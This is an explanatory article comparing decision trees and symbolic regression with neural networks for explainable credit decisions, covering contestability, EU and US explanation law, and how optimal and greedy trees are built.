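# Decision trees and symbolic regression as explainable alternatives to neural networks

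## Trees, formulas, neural networks and what counts as an explanation

Decision trees and symbolic regression are two ways to build a predictive model that a person can read from beginning to end. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about a case, with an answer at each end point, or leaf. Symbolic regression searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data, without fixing the formula's form in advance. Both methods work on tabular data, which has one row per case and one column per feature, a single input to the model such as an applicant's income. The usual alternative is a neural network, a model made of layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Neural networks can fit very complicated patterns, but their calculations are hard to follow.

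How much an explanation matters depends on how the model is used. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may want to know the reasons and dispute them, and in some places has a legal right to do so. If the bank used a short tree or formula, the reasons can be read directly from the model. Explaining a neural network's output requires a second method, and researchers disagree about how far to trust the explanations these methods produce.

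### An invented loan decision

In this invented example, a lender decides applications using three features: the number of late payments on the applicant's record, the debt ratio (the share of available credit the applicant has already used) and yearly income. The numbers below are also invented, but the features are realistic. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has used the debt ratio and the number of late payments in its credit models (Lipton, 2016, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*).

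The lender's first model is a tree with three questions and four leaves:

1. Does the applicant have two or more late payments? If yes, refuse. If no, go to question 2.
2. Is the debt ratio at most 0.40? If yes, approve. If no, go to question 3.
3. Is income at least 30,000? If yes, approve. If no, refuse.

Quinlan (1986) described how to classify a case in *Induction of Decision Trees*. One starts at the root, takes the branch that fits the answer, and repeats until reaching a leaf. In this tree, an applicant with one late payment, a debt ratio of 0.43 and an income of 28,000 gets three "no" answers and reaches a refusal. Someone with three late payments reaches a refusal after the first question, whatever their income.

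The second model is a formula of the kind that symbolic regression produces:

r = 0.8 × late payments + 4 × (debt ratio)²

Here r is a risk score, and the lender refuses when r exceeds 1.5. For the same applicant, r = 0.8 × 1 + 4 × 0.43² = 0.80 + 0.74 = 1.54. This is just above the threshold, so the formula also leads to a refusal.

Both models refuse the applicant, but for different reasons. In the tree, the applicant's income is part of the reason, and the single late payment does not count against the applicant. In the formula, the late payment makes up more than half of the score, and income does not appear.

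The third model is a small neural network with three units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, then outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. Income is expressed in tens of thousands, so 28,000 becomes 2.8.

| Unit | Weight on late payments | Weight on debt ratio | Weight on income | Constant | Output for this applicant | Weight in the final sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
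| A | 0.9 | 2.0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.72 | 1.6 |
| B | −0.5 | 3.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.35 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.4 | −1.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.935 | −0.7 |

Unit A, for example, computes 0.9 × 1 + 2.0 × 0.43 − 0.3 × 2.8 − 0.2 = 0.72. The network then combines the three outputs, with a last constant of −0.4:

s = 1.6 × 0.72 + 1.2 × 0.35 − 0.7 × 0.935 − 0.4 ≈ 0.52

A standard curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), turns this sum into an estimated probability of default of 0.63. The lender refuses loans when the estimate is above 0.5, so using the network also leads to a refusal.

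The network has sixteen weights and constants, and the lender could print them all on the refusal letter. Suppose the applicant then asks whether the late payment made the difference. It did not. With no late payments the sum in unit A turns negative, the unit outputs zero, and the final sum drops from 0.52 to 0.25, a default probability of 0.56, so the network would still refuse. Multiplying the weights gives a different, wrong answer. The weights on late payments are 0.9, −0.5 and 0.4, and the output of unit C counts in the applicant's favor while the other two count against. By this calculation, one late payment adds 1.6 × 0.9 − 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.56 to the final sum, and removing it would lower the sum to about −0.04, which would mean approval. The calculation fails because the effect of any weight depends on the values of the other inputs, so the applicant can learn what the late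 payment did only by running the whole network again. That is feasible with sixteen numbers, but networks in practical use have at least thousands of weights, and often many more.

### Where the two methods come from

Statisticians and computer scientists arrived at decision trees separately. In the early 1970s, Jerome Friedman, who led a computing group at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, was working on fast ways to find a data point's nearest neighbors by dividing the data into boxes. In *A Conversation with Jerry Friedman* (Fisher, 2015), he recalled realizing around 1974 that the boxes alone could classify the data. Leo Breiman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone had been pursuing similar ideas, and in 1984 the four published the method in a book, *Classification and Regression Trees*, which gave it the name CART.

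Ross Quinlan's work began with a chess problem posed by the computer scientist Donald Michie, who challenged researchers to produce a rule that would tell, from features of the position alone, whether the side with the knight loses a certain endgame within a fixed number of moves. Quinlan responded with ID3, a program that built on Hunt's Concept Learning System of 1966. The aim from the start was to produce readable rules. Expert systems of the time could need hundreds or thousands of rules, and interviews with specialists yielded a few per working day. Quinlan's later program, C4.5, was very similar to CART. According to *ACT* (2025), a proposal for extending trees to text, the two differ mainly in how they score a candidate question and whether a question may have more than two answers. Friedman credited Quinlan and the machine-learning community with making trees popular, and recalled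 that statisticians had looked at CART and asked what it was for.

Symbolic regression grew out of attempts to automate scientific discovery. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025) traces it to programs such as Langley's BACON of 1977, which looked for relationships between measured variables. Many current methods use genetic programming, which keeps a population of candidate formulas, recombines and alters them at random, and retains the ones that fit best. Cramer proposed the technique in 1985 and John Koza popularized it, according to *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023). Koza's 1990 Stanford report already lists symbolic regression among the technique's applications.

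Schmidt and Lipson (2009) drew wide attention with *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*. They recorded the motion of pendulums and of carts on an air track, and their program recovered each system's energy laws with no physics built in. For each system it returned about ten formulas, the most accurate it had found at different sizes, and Schmidt and Lipson picked the final one by inspection. Their method became a software tool, Eureqa. As Aldeia puts it, a formula is appealing because people can take it apart and study it as well as use it to make predictions. The intended readers were scientists, who have the training and time to do that. A loan applicant may have neither, so a formula that counts as short in physics could still be too long for a refusal letter.

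### Scoring a model

A model can match every past case and still do badly on new ones, so its builders need to score it on cases they did not use to build it. They build the model from some past cases, the training data, and hold back other cases, the test data, which they use only to score the finished model. Many studies also set aside validation data for choosing settings. For instance, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods and used half of each dataset for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing.

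Four scores come up repeatedly in the literature:

- Accuracy is the share of cases that the model classifies correctly.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares it classifies correctly within each class. If 90 of 100 borrowers repay, a model that approves everyone has an accuracy of 90% and a balanced accuracy of 50%.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.
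- R² applies to models that predict a number, and equals 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the mean of the true values. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the mean scores 0.

Each of these scores depends only on the model's outputs and the true outcomes, so an unreadable model may score as well as a readable one. Lipton argued that people who ask for interpretability must therefore want something these scores don't measure. For example, a refused applicant wants a reason they can check.

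### The model as its own explanation

A person can follow the whole calculation of an interpretable model, so the model is its own explanation. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output produced by a separate method after training. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models and that post-hoc explanations are a poor substitute. Part of the argument is almost purely logical. An explanation completely faithful to what the model computes could replace the model, so an explanation of a model too complex to read must be wrong somewhere.

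Rudin's other objection, which seems more serious in practice, is that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs almost perfectly and still give the wrong reasons. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in the datasets Rudin studied, so an explanation based on race could imitate the predictions fairly well while misinforming a defendant about how the prediction was made. The invented lender could make the same mistake. An explanation based on the applicant's income would fit the refusal, even though the formula does not use income.

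The logical argument applies only to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly true. For example, anyone with the weights can confirm that the invented network would have approved this applicant at an income of 36,000. Lipton was also more sympathetic to post-hoc explanation, since it allows the use of an opaque model with no loss of accuracy. People's explanations of their own decisions may also be post hoc, because separate processes could produce the decision and the explanation. Lipton still warned that a method that aims to satisfy its audience may produce plausible but misleading explanations.

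A readable form is also not enough if nobody outside the company can see it. Rudin uses "black box" for both a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and a function that is proprietary. The three-question tree is a black box in the second sense if the lender does not disclose it.

### Three senses of readable

Lipton distinguished three things people can mean when they call a model readable. Simulatability means that a person can run the whole model by hand in reasonable time. Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand how the training procedure arrives at a model and what the procedure guarantees.

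Simulatability depends mostly on size. A reader can work through either the invented tree or the formula in under a minute. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 leaves, though Lipton pointed out that the path for any one case may be short even when the whole tree is enormous. An applicant checking their own refusal has ten questions to answer, but one who suspects that the lender treats other people more leniently has to read all the leaves. For this reason, Billa and colleagues limited the ordinary trees in their comparison to a depth of six. Lipton concluded that no type of model is inherently readable and that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact network. The sixteen-number network supports this, since anyone with a calculator can run it in a few minutes.

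That network does badly on decomposability. Unit A adds late payments to the debt ratio and subtracts some income, and no ordinary word describes the result. Every question in the tree makes sense on its own. In the formula, each late payment subtracts 0.8 points, and because the debt ratio is squared, a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 subtracts three times as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.2. A model can also have readable parts but be too large to run by hand. Billa and colleagues put the explainable boosting machine in this group. It adds up one plotted curve per feature and a few two-feature terms. Even a readable part needs careful interpretation. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

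On algorithmic transparency, trees and formulas have less of an advantage than one might expect. For linear models there is a proof that training converges to a unique solution, and Lipton noted that deep networks offer nothing comparable. But Quinlan conceded that ID3 could not guarantee that it had not overlooked a better tree. Genetic programming starts from random formulas, so a second run on the same data may well end with a different one. (Billa and colleagues use "algorithmic transparency" for something else, namely that the path from input to output is open to scrutiny.)

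Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, treat the three properties as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not hold under Lipton's definitions. The small network is easy to run even though its units have no clear meaning, and a formula can be clear even if the search that found it was partly random. However, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues set a stricter standard for simulatability than Lipton does. They require that a person be able to reason about the model as a whole, and the network arguably fails that test.

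Which property an applicant needs depends on the complaint. The applicant only needs to run the model to check whether the lender applied its rule correctly, but has to know what each part does to argue that a particular feature should not have counted. The training procedure matters when the applicant objects to the rule itself, for example to a debt-ratio limit of 0.40 when 0.45 might have predicted defaults equally well.

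## What a person needs in order to challenge a decision

A refused loan applicant may want to know whether the lender's model is any good, how to get a loan next time, or whether there are grounds to reverse this refusal. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) calls these purposes justification, recourse and contestability, and argues that each requires different information.

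Justifying a model means showing that it is fit to use on all applicants. Experts score it on test data and check that it treats groups fairly, and the lender must show that they have done so. Applicants can't do this themselves, so they need trustworthy assurance that someone else has. Recourse is advice for one person's next application. For example, a lender might tell a refused applicant that an income of 30,000 would have been enough. Such advice assumes that the refusal was correct.

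Someone who contests a refusal assumes that the decision may be wrong. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They count a review, a correction or a rerun as revocation. Their standard is fairly low, since the information must show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review but not necessarily to overturn the decision.

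One explanation will rarely serve both recourse and a challenge. A lender and an applicant can cooperate over recourse, but they are opponents in a challenge. The applicant has to find the error, and the lender may prefer that nobody finds it. If the lender chooses which explanation to give, it can pick one that is true but useless for a challenge. Recourse also deals with things people can change, such as their savings, while many challenges concern things they can't, such as race or age.

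### How a decision can be wrong

Huang and Grote sort faulty decisions into those that discriminate, those that rely on patterns that do not hold for the person concerned, and those that result from errors in the data or the computation.

The main example of discrimination is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for low-skill service jobs. Employers turned him down after a personality test. To challenge this, Behm needed to know that a better test result would have led to an interview. He also had to show that his illness explained the result but did not affect his work, and he had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point. A case about race or sex can be simpler, because it may be enough to show that changing that one feature changes the outcome. But the applicant may have to check combinations. A model could reject a black woman who would also be rejected as a white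 woman or a black man, but accepted as a white man. With two suspect features there are three changes to test, and with five there are 31, even if each feature has only one alternative value.

The patterns a model learns can fail for individuals even when the model is accurate overall. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and iron deficiency causes fatigue, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. Even if the model is right for 95% of patients, he has good reason to think he is among the other 5%. To argue this, he has to know that his diet drove the prediction, and he needs some medical knowledge.

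Errors in the data or the computation can be much easier to expose. Aisha, another of their invented applicants, fails to get a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The bank may have used an outdated record, made a clerical error, or computed the ratio with the wrong formula. An explanation that mentioned the bank's limit might reveal the problem, but she isn't guaranteed to get one. It would be simpler for the bank to show her its record and ask whether it is correct.

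Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask the stricter question of what evidence should overturn a decision, given the lender's own standards. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with features x will repay, and let τ be the probability above which the lender is willing to lend. The lender should approve when p(x) > τ. In practice it has only an estimate, p̂, and its records of those features, x̃, so it approves when p̂(x̃) > τ. A refusal can therefore be wrong because the records are wrong, the estimate is wrong, or the features leave out something important.

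The most straightforward way to challenge a loan refusal is to show that it was based on incorrect records. If the model approves the loan once the records are corrected, the lender can defend the refusal only by questioning its own model. To make this challenge, the applicant needs to see the recorded values and find out what the model decides when given the correct ones.

It is harder to show that the estimate is wrong, since nobody knows p(x). Freiesleben and colleagues propose looking at a Rashomon set, a collection of other models that the lender could equally well have ended up with by using the same training process with different settings or random starting points. Suppose that 70 of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 30 approve. Only one answer is correct given the applicant's features, so at least 30 of the models are wrong, and a model drawn at random from the set has at least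 a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. That does not mean that a refusal already made has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the lender can respond by giving a good reason for preferring its model. A split of 70 to 30 still seems a fair ground for a review.

Freiesleben and colleagues call important facts that the features leave out "overruling evidence". Yaojun's diagnosis would be an example. They prove that ideal models make no more errors on average when they use more information, so such evidence is worth considering. But a lender usually has no model that can use it, so the applicant has to persuade a person. They set discrimination aside because their framework takes the lender's standards as given. They also prove that several popular post-hoc explanations, even combined with correct intuitions about lending, can show only that the model makes errors somewhere near the applicant's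 case.

A readable model supplies some of the information that these challenges require:

| Fault | Information that would expose it | What a readable model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use of a forbidden feature | Whether changing the feature changes the outcome | A reader can see whether the feature appears at all |
| Indirect discrimination, for example through zip codes | Outcomes for many applicants from different groups | A reader can see the zip code but not whom it disadvantages |
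| A pattern that does not fit the person | The pattern, and facts about the person that the model lacks | The pattern |
| A wrong record | The recorded values | Whether the correction would change the decision |
| A wrongly computed feature | The lender's method of computing it | Nothing, if the model starts from the finished feature |
| An estimate that equally good models do not share | The decisions of those other models | Nothing by itself |

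### The EU right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 permits them if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the basis is contract or consent, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in Recital 71, part of the non-binding preamble, so researchers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

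The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough. The agency disclosed nothing further, but the Vienna city council, which had to enforce the ruling, accepted that the agency had done its duty.

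CK went to court again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the agency had to disclose. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check these, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. This comes close to requiring that CK be able to recalculate the score herself. The Vienna court believed that without this information no one could verify the agency's account, and it referred the matter to the CJEU.

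The CJEU set a different standard. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The Court suggested that companies could tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. *Explaining Credit Scores* points out that neither a complex formula nor a detailed step-by-step account of the procedure is sufficient under the ruling. European data protection authorities had already advised companies to find simple ways of stating the reasons, without necessarily disclosing the full algorithm (Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*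 quotes their guidelines).

A lender therefore can't satisfy the GDPR just by attaching its tree or formula to the refusal letter. But the Court objected to explanations that people can't understand, and a short model is much easier to explain clearly. With the three-question tree from the invented example, the lender could write: "We refused your application because your debt ratio is 0.43, above our limit of 0.40, and your income is 28,000, below our minimum of 30,000 for such cases. Meeting either limit would have led to approval." The applicant learns which data decided the outcome and how, and gets two counterfactuals.

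The invented formula needs more explanation, since a squared debt ratio would mean little to many applicants. The lender could explain that the late payment contributed 0.80 points and the debt ratio 0.74, that the limit is 1.5, and that the applicant would have succeeded without the late payment or with a debt ratio of 0.41. If the formula had twenty symbols, including logarithms or products of several features, the lender would be close to handing over what the Court rejected. It could still calculate counterfactuals exactly but would struggle to describe how the formula used the applicant's data.

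*Going Beyond “Computer Says No”* (2026) observes that the CJEU left open what counts as "meaningful" information. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that in earlier rulings, an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court asked only for the average weight of each factor across all cases. The CJEU's adviser, the Advocate General, also wanted reasons for the individual result. Averages alone can mislead, since income might carry half the weight overall while credit history decides a particular case. The CJEU's requirement that people understand how the company used their own data seems to favor individual reasons. A decision tree can provide these through the path a case follows, and its full set of leaves gives the general rule.

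The word "actually" in the Court's standard may be important, because it seems to rule out the explanations Rudin warned about, which fit the outcome but are wrong about the reasons for it. A lender that uses a neural network would have to show that its explanation is not one of these. The applicant will find it hard to check any explanation without technical information. Metikoš, in *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the judgment "a pyrrhic victory for contestation", partly because the Court excluded in-depth technical disclosure and introduced a burdensome procedure for trade secrets.

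Under that procedure, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved, as Austrian law generally did. Trade secrets are arguably a bigger problem for small models than for large ones. The letter above reveals two of the tree's three thresholds, and a few letters to different applicants would reveal the whole tree. A single explanation of a neural network reveals much less, so a company that sells scores has a commercial reason to avoid readable models.

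### Scores bought from an agency

Lenders often buy a score instead of calculating one. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023, case C-634/21), a German bank had refused a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The bank made the final decision, so it was unclear whether Article 22 covered the agency. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

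The SCHUFA judgment stops banks from using an agency's score to avoid the duty to explain. A bank could use a tree with three questions, the first being whether the agency's score is above 600. Anyone could follow the tree, but most of the reasoning would be hidden in the score. The applicant can now demand an explanation from the agency as well. The bank's model is only as readable as its input features, which is part of what Lipton meant by decomposability.

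### Newer EU rules on credit and AI

Member states had to apply the EU's new consumer credit directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, from November 20, 2026. It has a broader trigger than the GDPR, because Article 18(8) applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the decision. The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. They can also express their view and ask the lender to review the outcome. Górski thinks the meaning of "logic" is still far from clear. It could cover anything from a notice that the lender used AI to a full set of equations.

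The same directive also limits what a lender may consider. Article 18(3) requires assessments to use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. An applicant who can see the features in a tree or formula can check directly whether they meet this requirement. If the tree used data about the applicant's friends on a social network, the applicant would have obvious grounds for a challenge.

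Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III. People have this right if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. The right was due to apply from August 2, 2026, according to the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025). In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus moved the date for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, so in practice Article 86 will apply from then, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

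Refused borrowers may gain little from Article 86 even then. Annex III includes credit scoring, but Article 86 applies only "to the extent" that other EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that the credit directive displaces it. That wording may leave some room to argue that Article 86 still applies if courts read the directive's right narrowly, for instance as not covering the AI system's role in the wider procedure. Article 86 is likely to matter more in areas such as hiring, which have no comparable special rule.

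### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the specific principal reasons, so a lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored, even when applicants can't see what a factor has to do with repaying a loan. But according to the official commentary on the regulation, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be an adequate reason.

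A notice can therefore comply with American law and still be of little use in challenging a decision. An applicant who reads "debt ratio" on the letter learns neither the recorded value nor the limit. The recorded value would be the most useful to someone in Aisha's position.

In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that lenders can't excuse a vague notice by saying they don't understand their own model. Lenders that use post-hoc explanations must also be able to confirm that these are accurate, which the bureau warned might be impossible for less interpretable models. The bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it applies whether or not the circular stands.

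None of these rules requires an interpretable model, though the bureau's warning comes closest. Legislators on both sides of the Atlantic have regulated what information a person receives and let companies choose the model. A lender may use a neural network if it can explain the network's decisions accurately and clearly. The law can still favor readable models indirectly, since they make such explanations easier to produce and to defend in court.

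### Whether technical explanations serve the legal purpose

Górski thinks much of the effort to explain models is misdirected. Developers designed most explanation methods to help themselves find bugs and improve their models, and consumers can do little with the output. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with transparency rules without helping anyone. Górski extends this criticism to readable models. Banks often choose simple models, but mainly because their own staff can work with them, and Górski considers formulas and numerical weights useless to the ordinary customer.

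Górski instead proposes a justification like a judge's, which sets out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them to the outcome. Nobody expects a judge to describe the brain activity behind a verdict. On this view, a letter refusing a loan should report that the lender used a debt ratio limit of 0.40 and explain why exceeding it is a good reason to refuse.

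Some evidence suggests that existing explanations serve lawyers badly. Legal experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) found post-hoc explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Górski cites earlier experiments in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret passages of text with the words most relevant to the classification highlighted. Because these studies tested explanations of opaque models on legal professionals, they provide little evidence about how a refused borrower would react to a sentence stating the limit used in a decision tree.

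A written justification can also be persuasive but wrong about what the model did. Górski suggests that language models might draft the justifications, but acknowledges that these models can state false information as fact and proposes to constrain them with logical rules. A readable decision model would make this safer, because anyone with access to it could compare the justification with the calculation. But the model can't provide the whole justification. A training program might set a limit of 0.40 because it separated past defaulters from other borrowers, and the lender would still have to defend using that limit on a new applicant.

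Other researchers disagree about how much explanation rights can achieve. *An Uninterpretable Right* calls them a reassuring but misleading response to a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), co-written by a legal expert, is more constructive. It matches the properties of explanation methods to the requirements of the AI Act and ranks the methods by their potential for compliance. The ranking could help a company choose a method, but a high rank does not show that an applicant could use the explanation to win a challenge.

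Freiesleben and colleagues respond by reading the GDPR more broadly. They argue that people may already have a right to see the data held about them, to learn how the model would treat other inputs, and to know how far equally good models disagree about their case. On their reading, the right to express a view would also let people submit evidence that could overrule the decision. They accept that this goes well beyond what the CJEU has required, would be costly, and could expose proprietary information. But they answer that if a company can't support a real challenge, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision at all. A lender with a small tree could provide much of this by giving the applicant the tree and the record it used, but the lender would still have to train other models to find out whether they agree.

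## Building a decision tree that is small and accurate

Unlike the invented lender, which was given its three-question tree, a real lender has to work out the questions from its records of past borrowers. The method it uses affects both the tree's accuracy and the number of questions an applicant has to read. Most tree-building programs choose one question at a time and never go back to change it. They finish in seconds but can miss much better trees. Newer programs search for the best tree of a given size and prove that no other tree of that size does better on the training data.

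### Choosing one question at a time

A tree-building program starts with all the training cases and a list of candidate questions. Each yes-or-no feature provides one question, and each numerical feature provides one for every pair of neighboring values in the data, with the threshold halfway between them. For example, if past applicants had debt ratios of 0.20, 0.36 and 0.44, the program considers thresholds of 0.28 and 0.40.

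A good question leaves groups in which most people had the same outcome. The two usual measures of how mixed a group is are entropy, H, and Gini impurity, G. If p is the share of the group that defaulted, then:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

G(p) = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

Both are zero for a group in which everyone repaid or everyone defaulted. They peak at p = 0.5, where the entropy is 1 bit and the Gini impurity is 0.5. A question that divides n cases into groups of n₁ and n₂, with default rates p₁ and p₂, has an information gain of:

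gain = H(p) − (n₁/n) H(p₁) − (n₂/n) H(p₂)

The program picks the question with the largest gain, splits the cases by their answers, and repeats the process within each group. CART normally does the same but uses Gini impurity instead of entropy. C4.5 uses entropy but divides the gain by the entropy of the split itself, because questions with many possible answers would otherwise score too high.

Choosing the question that leaves the fewest errors works badly, because a useful question may not change the number of errors. Each leaf predicts the most common outcome among its training cases. Suppose 20 of 100 borrowers defaulted, and a question splits the 100 into 50 with no defaults and 50 with 20 defaults. Most borrowers repaid in both groups, so the tree still predicts repayment for everyone and still makes 20 errors, even though the question has isolated 50 safe borrowers. The question does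 reduce the Gini impurity, which CART uses, from 0.32 to 0.24. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) compared these measures on 109 datasets and found that trees built one question at a time were significantly more accurate with entropy or Gini impurity than with a count of errors.

The program stops dividing a group when all its cases have the same outcome, when the tree reaches a depth limit, or when the new groups would be too small. If it stops too late, the last questions fit accidents in the training data. CART and C4.5 therefore grow a large tree and then prune it. CART adds a fixed penalty for each leaf and removes branches that prevent too few errors to outweigh the penalty for their extra leaves. C4.5 makes a pessimistic estimate of each leaf's errors, using the upper end of a confidence interval. Suppose 20 past applicants, one of whom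 defaulted, reach the same point in the tree, and two further questions divide them into leaves of ten, nine and one, none of which has any training errors. The pessimistic estimates for these three leaves add up to about 3.3 errors. A single leaf that predicts repayment for all 20 makes one training error, but its estimate is only about 2.5, so C4.5 removes both questions.

### When the best-looking question is the wrong one

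Programs of this kind are called greedy because they take the largest immediate gain. A small example shows how this can fail. There are 80 cases with three yes-or-no features, A, B and C, and 20 cases for each combination of A and B. The outcome is positive when exactly one of A and B is true. C is a weak clue that agrees with the outcome in 12 of every 20 cases.

The outcome is positive in 20 of the 40 cases where A is true and in 20 of the 40 where A is false. Splitting on A leaves both groups as mixed as before, so its information gain is zero. The same is true of B. C has a small gain of 0.029 bits, because the outcome is positive in 24 of the 40 cases where C is true and in 16 of the 40 where it is false, which lowers the entropy from 1 to 0.971.

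The greedy program therefore tests C first and gets 32 of the 80 cases wrong, or 40%. A second layer of tests doesn't help, because among the cases where C is true, splitting on either A or B leaves 12 of every 20 cases positive on both sides. The best tree of depth two tests A and then B, has four leaves, and makes no errors.

If the greedy program is allowed a third layer and accepts questions with no immediate gain, it will also reach zero errors, but with eight leaves. Pruning can't remove C from this tree, because it only cuts branches and C is at the root. C therefore appears as the first question in every decision, and an applicant could waste a challenge on it even though it makes no difference once A and B are known.

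Real data rarely contain such a clean pattern. But Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) prove in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* that for any depth limit, there are problems where a greedy tree does barely better than guessing, while a partly exhaustive search finds a tree that is almost always right.

### Searching for the best tree

To look for the best tree, one first has to say what "best" means. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, minimize the sum of the error rate and a charge for size:

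cost = (errors / n) + λ × (number of leaves)

The number λ is the price of a leaf. At λ = 0.01, an additional leaf is worth having only if it corrects more than 1% of the training cases. The trees from the example then have these costs:

| Tree | Leaves | Error rate | Cost at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 1 | 50% | 0.51 |
| C only | 2 | 40% | 0.42 |
| C, then A or B | 4 | 40% | 0.44 |
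| C, then A, then B | 8 | 0% | 0.08 |
| A, then B | 4 | 0% | 0.04 |

At depth two, the greedy tree has an objective value of 0.44, or 0.42 after pruning, and the optimal tree has a value of 0.04. But if λ were above 1/6, even the perfect four-leaf tree would have a higher objective value than a single leaf, so the best tree would have no splits.

Finding the tree that best balances size and accuracy is hard because there are so many possible trees. For a dataset with 1,030 rows and eight numerical features, Heredia Galleguillos, Chumpitaz-Flores and Hua (2025) calculate in *RS-ORT* that a tree of depth two, which has three questions, allows up to 8³ × 1,029 × 514² combinations of features and thresholds, or about 139 billion. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that finding a tree that classifies every case correctly with the fewest questions on average is NP-complete. This means that no known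 method solves every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Demirović, Lukina and colleagues (2020) note in *MurTree* that the proof extends easily to finding the most accurate tree within a depth limit.

This result matters less for very small trees. *Provably optimal decision trees with arbitrary splitting rules in polynomial time* (He and Little, 2025) gives an algorithm for trees with K questions chosen from M candidates. Its worst-case running time is proportional to K! × n × M^K, where n is the number of cases. This is polynomial in n and M when K is fixed. But the exponent of M is K, which is 3 for a full tree of depth two and 15 for one of depth four, so a practical program has to avoid examining most of the trees.

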